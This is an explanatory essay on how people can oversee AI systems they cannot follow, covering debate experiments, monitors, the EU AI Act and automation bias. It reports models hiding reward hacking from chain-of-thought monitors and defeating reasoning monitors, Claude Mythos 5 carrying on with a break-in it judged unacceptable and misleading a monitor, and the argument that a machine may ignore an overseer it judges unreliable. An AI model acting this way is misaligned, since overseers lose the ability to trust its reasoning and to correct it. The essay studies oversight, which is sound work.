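The person responsible also needs the means to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that someone has to assign, staff and train for. The researchers argue that to intervene, an overseer must be able to recognise when something is wrong and have the power to do something about it. An overseer without that power is responsible but has only the illusion of control. In a hospital, they would have a radiologist correct individual reports, a developer watch for a decline across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer with the authority to order the hospital to have the model retrained. That seems sensible,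 though sharing the work among more people makes it easier to end up like the programmers and the commanders.

### What a system's own record can't show

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to update its billing service. The agent reaches the service through an alias, a label that another system translates into an address. The alias leads to the billing service one day, but by another day someone has pointed it at the payroll service, which sends back the same responses. The agent's instructions, actions and logs are identical on both days, but on the second day it has changed the wrong service.

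*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to prove that a monitor can't always tell whether a system has drifted from its goal. A monitor that reads only the system's own record receives the same input on both days, so it must give the same verdict both times and be wrong once. More monitors, or cleverer ones, won't help if they read the same record. Someone has to bring in outside information, such as a verified identity for each service. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where outside information or human judgement enters.

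Li and colleagues cite an audit that found errors like this in early 2026, when about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist. A made-up title looks just like a real one, so readers can't spot it by studying the paper, but they can by searching for the title.

The proof is sound but limited. It applies only where two such runs are possible, which somebody has to show for each system. It also applies equally to a person reading the logs, and an automatic identity check would solve the billing problem, so the proof doesn't show that the outside information must come from people. Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement can't be eliminated, but for a different reason. They consider only systems that serve human purposes, and they argue that somebody has to authorise those purposes. That is close to true by definition and wouldn't persuade Sutton.

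They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether the system will keep its goal forever. A system can be built to simulate any given program and switch goals if that program ever stops, so a way to predict the switch would solve the halting problem. The proof covers all possible systems over unlimited time, so it doesn't tell us how often real systems drift. For a system like the one in the proof, one can still check any fixed number of steps by simulating them. Li and colleagues take the result as a reason to keep checking while a system runs.

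### How often to check

They offer a rule for how far apart the checks can be. Suppose each step of a task is right with a probability of at least p, provided that all the steps before it were right. Then the probability that L steps in a row are all right is at least p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. If people want this to be no lower than some target τ, the longest stretch they can allow between checks is

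L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding down.

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, this gives

ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = −0.693 / −0.0513 = 13.5,

so L* is 13. Thirteen steps in a row have at least a 51% chance of all being right, but for fourteen steps the guarantee is only 49%. With steps that are 99% reliable, the same sum gives 68.97, so L* is 68. Cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the stretch about five times as long.

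A target of 50% is very tolerant, since it allows an even chance that something has gone wrong by the time anyone checks. With a target of 90% and steps that are 95% reliable, people would have to check after every second step. People have to choose the target themselves, because the formula doesn't determine it.

The value of p is a bigger problem. To measure it, people need a trusted way to tell right steps from wrong ones, and they lack one when the work is beyond them. The same value also has to hold at every step, although some steps are harder than others. And the formula counts all mistakes equally. Claude Mythos 5's break-in followed from its wrong early conclusion that everything around it was simulated, and a mistake like that matters far more than a typing error. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring an extra check before any serious action that people can't undo.

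The formula also leaves out how good the checks are. A 100-step task with a check every 13 steps has eight checks. If each step is 95% reliable and each check corrects 99% of the stretches that contain errors, the chance that any of the eight checks leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. If the checks correct only 90%, that limit rises to 33%.

A single check at the end gives a limit of only 1%, but Li and colleagues warn against concluding that checking once is better. The 3.8% includes errors that one check misses and a later check repairs, and both figures are upper limits, so the true risks could be in either order. The 1% limit also holds only if a single check is as good at finding a mistake among 100 steps as among 13, and a check at the end would come too late if the agent had deleted a database at step 20.

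### Checking can be easier than finding

This view assumes that people can check work they couldn't have done, and often they can. Suppose you have to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If you try the primes in order, 22 will fail before you get to 83. But if someone tells you that 8,051 = 83 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication.

You also don't need to know how they found it. They might have guessed, tried all the primes, or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The multiplication is just as convincing in each case, so you can safely accept an answer like this from a source you neither understand nor trust. The advantage of checking over searching also grows with the size of the number. Doubling the number of digits makes long multiplication take about four times as much work, but it roughly squares the number of divisions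 to try.

Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easy to check in the same way, but other answers are harder to check. If a model produces a railway timetable that is supposed to be the cheapest possible, anyone can add up what it costs, but they might have to search through a huge number of alternatives to confirm that none is cheaper. Similarly, confirming that a chess move wins requires considering every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on.

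### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to check claims like these. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. Developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters. Irving and colleagues hoped that a debater arguing for a false answer would usually lose, because its opponent would be able to find the flaw and show it to the judge.

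Suppose a company has made 1,024 payments. One debater claims that they add up to £3 million, and the other says that this is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add them up, so she asks the first debater for the total of each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the second debater picks it. The first debater then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds a single payment is left, and the judge checks it against the receipt. She doesn't have to trust either debater, as long as the second one wants to win.

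*The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can get the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Most computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than the set of problems whose answers a judge could check alone.

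Real debaters don't play perfectly, and few arguments split as neatly as a list of payments. A debater might also produce a long argument that must contain an error that not even the opponent can find. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments and have proposed versions of debate that would reduce the problem.

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are other ideas for helping weak overseers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, in which people break a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) covers recursive reward modelling, in which developers train models to predict what people would prefer and use them to give feedback to other models. Debate has an advantage over both because one of the debating systems has an incentive to look for mistakes.

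### What the debate experiments found

The early experiments had mixed results. In 2022 short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate about stories that the judges couldn't read, and the judges were right 84% of the time. They were right 74% of the time with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A year later Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% when they had no help, and weaker models acting as judges got 76% right, compared with 48%.

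In both studies the judges lacked information, because the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. The people who will oversee advanced AI may instead lack ability. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran debates in 2024 without a hidden text, the judges didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the questions on their own.

The results for consultancy also matter because asking a chatbot to justify its answer is a form of consultancy, not debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that human judges in the 2023 consultancies made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

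In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often oversight succeeds as the overseen system grows stronger than its overseer. They used four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, and rated the players on chess's Elo scale. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger, which in chess would mean about ten wins for every loss, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that success fell in all four of these games as the overseen system got stronger.

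The most informative recent study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its five experiments involved 507 people in total and gave the debaters no hidden text. The judges had to choose between a true and a false statement about a subject they knew little about. About half started with a mistaken belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued the two sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

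Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who felt very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, which would help an overseer decide when to look further.

This is evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% isn't much better than tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Their statistical test doesn't support this (p = 1.0), so the rise could easily be due to chance.

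Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to help them, and the results may reflect the questions more than they reflect AI judges.

Carro and colleagues summarise other work from 2026 that used debate to train models. One group found that training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another found the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task was for), compared with standard training on AI feedback. A third found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters far more capable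 than the judge should meet that condition easily, but Engels and colleagues found that oversight got worse as the gap in capability grew.

### When the goal is wrong

A council may specify that a bridge must carry heavy lorries but forget about the wind. The bridge will pass its test and might still fall down in a storm. Wiener worried about misstated purposes like this, and better checking doesn't fix them, because the check uses the same faulty specification. People can also misread what a check covers, as with the Navier–Stokes result, where Lean had checked a different argument from the written one.

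Defenders of the view reply that people don't have to state the goal correctly the first time, as long as they can change it. But then the system has to let them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017, in what they called the off-switch game, that a machine can have a reason to do so if it is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth £10,000 to its owner and a 20% chance of costing her £20,000. Going ahead is worth £4,000 on average:

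0.8 × £10,000 − 0.2 × £20,000 = £4,000.

If the machine asks her first and she can always tell a good plan from a bad one, she will block the bad ones. Asking is then worth £8,000, so a machine whose only goal is to serve her interests will ask.

This depends on her judgement being good. If she is wrong a third of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, asking her is worth only £4,000, the same as going ahead without asking. If she is wrong more often than that, the machine estimates that it would serve her better by ignoring her. This is a problem for the view that people can direct what they don't understand, because people who can't understand a plan are more likely to misjudge it.

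One solution is to require AI to defer to people, however good their judgment is. Microsoft took this approach in September 2026 when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must stay within their authorised scope. The code ranks above the policies of the business that runs a model, which rank above the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can override the rules on human control.

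These rules also rank above finishing the task, so a model should fail a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains. Under the draft, someone who wants to stop a model doesn't have to show that she understands what it is doing or that she is right. She has the same kind of authority as a train passenger, who can pull the emergency cord without understanding how the train works.

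Microsoft still wants people to understand some of what its models do. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, the draft would also require models to communicate in ways people can understand and bar them from hiding their reasoning from reviewers. The draft states that the models aren't conscious, but its shutdown rules would make just as much sense if they were.

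Under a rule like this, people will sometimes stop a good plan. In the example above, an owner who is wrong 40% of the time would lose £800 on average each time the decision went to her. But that figure comes from the machine's estimate of its plan, and the owner keeps the power to stop the plan partly in case that estimate is wrong. The loss seems worth accepting for actions she can't reverse.

It is too early to say whether the rules would work, because Microsoft hasn't trained any models on the draft. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that a revised version will guide Microsoft's models from 2027. Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet was real, and carried on. Microsoft has asked the public where its wording is too loose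 to evaluate and how to be more concrete about "human flourishing", so it evidently doesn't think it has stated its goals perfectly.

### Questions with no answer to check

Arithmetic can't determine what a school should teach or what a laboratory should study next. Li and colleagues separate such questions from proof checking and would let AI systems advise on them while people make the decisions.

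Defenders can say that many of these questions have no checkable answer because they are about what people want. If a city has to choose between cheaper water and a fuller river, there is no hidden fact for a machine to discover, and the city's voters are entitled to decide. This reply is good but incomplete, because the voters need to know how much cheaper the water would be and what would happen to the river. If they can learn that only from the system, whoever frames the options may settle the choice, as the official who proposed the school budget did.

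Other questions do have an answer, but it comes too late. Nobody can check today whether a dam will still be safe in fifty years. Defenders suggest testing the system on similar questions whose answers people already know, auditing a sample of its work, and running small trials. A city can try closing a reservoir for a week, but it can't undo the demolition of a dam. For irreversible decisions, people have to rely on argument, and the debate experiments don't yet give them much reason for confidence.

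### Checkers that make the same mistakes

People don't have time to check everything, so AI systems will do much of the checking. If a checker resembles the system it checks, both may miss the same errors. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than smaller ones. When the judges on a panel were similar, a minority with the right answer adopted the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even though the judges who were right had been more confident.

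This pattern reversed with diverse panels. That supports the defenders' main reply, which is to combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as a proof checker, a practical test, a model from another company and a person. Li and colleagues also point to experiments in which a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer to use. People can also test a checker by planting errors for it to find, although this measures only how well it catches the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

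*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats the person as a checker who also makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these two kinds of error together let a false claim pass one round of checking 25% of the time. If the rounds are independent, a false claim will pass five rounds about 0.1% of the time. But if every round misses the same false claims, the rate stays at 25% no matter how many rounds there are.

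Developers can measure the first of these error rates by testing the checks. The second depends on how carefully people check results when the machine is usually right and there is a lot to check, so someone has to watch people doing this work to measure it.

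## How well people oversee systems they cannot follow

For decades, researchers have studied how people check machines, first in cockpits and control rooms and more recently in hospitals and software companies. Both views about direction depend on what they found. People who reliably catch a machine's mistakes can stay in charge without following its steps, but the power to refuse gives them little control if they miss most of those mistakes.

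### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the courts. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

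- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on what such systems produce
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

This list requires people to know what the system can and can't do, as the tracing condition for meaningful human control does. Nothing on it requires them to follow the system's reasoning. The law requires only that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, so a provider could comply by supplying a good manual, even if nobody reads it. The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for policing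 and border control.

The Act calls for "effective" oversight, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that somebody still has to define what that means. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to find out whether the person beside it would press it at the right moment.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that postponed them entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

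Even then, the requirements may not cover many AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also think the Act's oversight rules fit agents badly, because people use agents to avoid supervising each step. In one of their examples, Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude chose popular drinks and found suppliers, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A similar system at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An overseer reviewing each discount separately might have approved most of them.

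### When the machine is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on at any moment. But they still have to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest conditions. She called this basic difficulty an irony of automation. For example, if an autopilot has flown every routine flight for a year, the pilot may have to fly by hand for the first time that year during a storm.

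Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is a separate problem because it can affect people who have lost none of their skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 45% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped but did not solve the problem. The radiologists were trained for this work and had the images in front of them, so they had what they needed to notice the mistakes.

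Better AI can make people less careful. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua (also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*), recruiters with high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse decisions than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. People also sometimes give too little weight to correct AI output.

Article 14 tries to counter this bias by keeping overseers aware of it. That seems worth doing, but overseers can't work out which of a machine's suggestions to reject just from knowing that they tend to agree with it.

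### Person and machine together

The largest early review of how people and AI perform together is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare such different tasks they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

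g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and a g of 0.5 means the team did better by half a standard deviation.

Teams of a person and an AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the person was better than the AI, the team did better than the person alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

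One set of experiments in the review shows both effects. People and an AI system sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones and classified pictures of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for judging who was right when they disagreed with it.

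Some arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A person overrules a share c of its wrong answers and, by mistake, a share s of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c.

This is higher than a only if

c / s > a / (1 − a).

A person overseeing a system that is right 73% of the time improves on its accuracy only if she overrules its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which she overrules its right ones. If the system is right 99% of the time, she has to overrule wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate. If she wrongly overrules just 1% of that system's right answers, she has to catch more than 99% of its mistakes to improve on it. If she caught only half, the final answers would be right 98.5% of the time, less often than the system's own.

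Accuracy isn't always the right measure, though. Accepting a wrong "no tumour" result may lead to a patient's death, whereas overruling a correct one may only lead to a second scan. An overseer who lowers the average score can still be worth having if she prevents the worst mistakes. Most of the experiments in the review didn't measure whether overseers did this.

They also predate most current AI, but the newest review, which is limited to generative AI, found losses too. There had been some reason to think the losses were fading because, as *Confirmation bias* notes, the first review found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published the second review in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and its studies are almost entirely different from those in the first.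 People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons had also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

The estimated loss is larger than in the first review, but the margins of error overlap (−0.52 to −0.18, compared with −0.39 to −0.07), so we can't conclude that teams are getting worse. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained itself, whereas the first review found no significant benefit from explanations. Both findings are exploratory, since the studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the systems in it are probably well behind those of late 2026.

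AI agents did nearly all the work on this second review, which is part of our best evidence on how well people check AI. The agents searched 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from another family checked more. The researchers warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

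Overseers can be useful without outperforming the machine, which is the most demanding standard one could set for them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can work. A person can take over when the system reaches the limits of its competence, catch particular errors, or rely on the system so selectively that the two together outperform either alone. The reviews show that people usually fall short of the third. Someone who can't improve on a machine's diagnoses may still be able to run the clinic when the machine breaks down, provided that relying on it hasn't left her out of practice, as Bainbridge warned it could.

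### More than anyone can read

The experiments in these reviews mostly gave people one answer at a time to examine. An agent can take hundreds of steps on one task, faster than anyone can read them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this changes the overseer's job. To judge one request for approval, she may need to know the agent's plan, what it has done, which tools it is using and what could go wrong next. The overseer is usually the person who wanted the task done, so she also has her own work to do.

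Many agents ask for permission before they act, but this gives people less control than it seems to. People who have to approve many requests stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also develop rules of thumb; experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable most of the time, so people tend to keep using them until one fails badly.

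Mitchell and colleagues think that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. People who hand over difficult work get less practice at weighing evidence, and people who start out with an agent may never learn the work. Approvals from tired overseers could then become training data, which would teach later models that careless work is acceptable. They recommend pausing deliberately at important points, rotating overseers, and having people keep doing some of the work themselves.

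Their paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is programmers' own accounts of how tedious the job has become, and some is a preliminary finding that people who write essays with AI show weaker brain connectivity. Research on other kinds of automation gives good reason to expect skills to fade, but how fast they fade in people who supervise AI agents is much less certain.

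It is also hard to tell from a firm's records whether its reviewers are keeping up. Suppose programmers with AI agents propose twice as many code changes as before, and the share that the firm later undoes doesn't rise. That would be encouraging, because the share would probably rise if reviewers were approving bad code.

However, firms undo only the changes that somebody finds fault with. A change that makes the code harder to maintain, or opens a security hole that nobody has used yet, would count as a success. Software also has automatic tests, which catch many mistakes that a tired reviewer misses. Recommendations about reservoirs would have no such tests, and if their number doubled, an official who had spent half an hour on each would have to spend fifteen minutes or work twice as long.

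### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning could make the overseer's job easier, because it may reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out. Google uses other AI models to read its agents' reasoning. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi discusses at length in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts this among Google's most effective techniques. The method works only if the reasoning keeps revealing such plans, and it may stop doing so if developers punish models for what they write.

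Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any product. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as rigging the test that a program has to pass. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

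If those marks are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from one pair of small runs. Google says it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, and urges other developers to do the same.

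Written reasoning can fail an overseer in ways other than leaving things out. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that people often treat as one. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is useful to a monitor if it helps the monitor detect a given behaviour more accurately than a simple rule could. Reasoning can have one property without the other. A mechanic's honest notes may not help a car owner who can't tell from them that the brakes are unsafe. A burglar's false alibi can be very useful to a detective if it includes a detail that only the burglar could know.

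In one test, researchers altered the internal activity linked to spotting a flaw in a DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they made random changes. This is modest evidence that the model's written reasoning was related to how it reached its answer. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models couldn't make good use of the reasoning, even with the code and a correct reference answer beside it. The jury's verdicts exactly matched the human experts' 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

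In one case, the model's explanation was that a special character hidden in some text would make a program set aside too little memory. All three jurors accepted this explanation, which was fluent and used the right terms. Human experts rejected it because every function involved stops reading at that character, so the memory was sufficient. Like the radiologists with their mammograms, the jurors had everything they needed to see that the explanation was wrong.

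In their second study, Li and colleagues gave a model factual questions with hints attributed to an authority. This time, a monitor correctly identified when the model had changed its answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, and seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the change failed. So the monitor's success was not evidence that the model's reasoning was faithful.

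An overseer mostly cares whether a model's written reasoning is useful, but its faithfulness matters when a monitor has to rely on what the model writes about itself. During Claude Mythos 5's break-in, what the model wrote about itself in its reasoning misled a monitor. It would be safer to run one monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, and to look into cases where they disagree.

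A model might also deliberately leave things out of its written reasoning. According to thezvi's summary, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, because the hardest tasks are where a model most needs written reasoning. However, an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was even better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for it didn't exist.

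### What looking inside can tell an overseer

Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity, so it doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. For a frontier model, it can currently provide warnings more easily than explanations. A probe can watch for a pattern that researchers already know how to recognise, and thezvi lists probes among the safeguards that Google runs while Argon is in use. After Mythos 5's break-in, Anthropic's experimental tool suggested that the model had sometimes registered the internet as real. The tool can be wrong, but an overseer who had seen that result during the break-in would have had a good reason to stop the run.

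Warnings are less helpful when the danger is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 95% of dangerous actions while wrongly flagging 1% of safe ones. In 10,000 actions it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. People who had to check every alarm would soon tire and start approving actions without looking carefully. The probe is still useful for choosing which 1% of the work people should read.

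A probe may also add less than it seems to. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning included certain steps, such as tracing data through code. The probes worked well, but programs that read only the text of the reasoning did about as well, so the probes added little to what the text already showed.

Researchers can't yet explain to the official why a frontier model recommends closing a reservoir. They would need something like the full account they have of the network that adds by rotation, and no one appears to have produced one for a frontier model's decision. If a probe indicated that the model was relying on the algae reading, the official could have the sensor tested, which would be better than accepting or refusing the recommendation blindly. But she would have to trust that the probe was right and that nothing else had influenced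 the recommendation more.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Overseers could also catch up by learning from the machine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Some of what it learned might be new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such knowledge inside AlphaZero's network and teach it to people.

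Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts, represented as directions like those that probes detect. They kept the concepts that a second network could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human play. For each one, they collected chess positions in which it strongly affected AlphaZero's choice of move. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions involving the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

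Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the gain may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The players were also among the best in the world, so the result doesn't show that a club player could learn the same things. Chess is also a favourable case, because a strong program can confirm whether a move is good and nobody is harmed while the students learn.

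Still, the experiment weakens the worry that researchers can find only what they already understand, because at least some of AlphaZero's concepts were new to people and could still be learned. People could decode the addition network because they knew the mathematics it used. Schut and colleagues could teach a concept without first naming it or describing it in words. They found chess positions that illustrated it, and the grandmasters learned it from those examples.

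Learning a machine's concepts is different from supervising it. The grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in selected positions, but nobody asked them to spot its mistakes, and they would still lose to it. An engineer who learned, as they did, what a model looks for in a reservoir could ask it better questions, but she would need to learn this before the decision was due and keep learning as newer models replaced the one she had studied.
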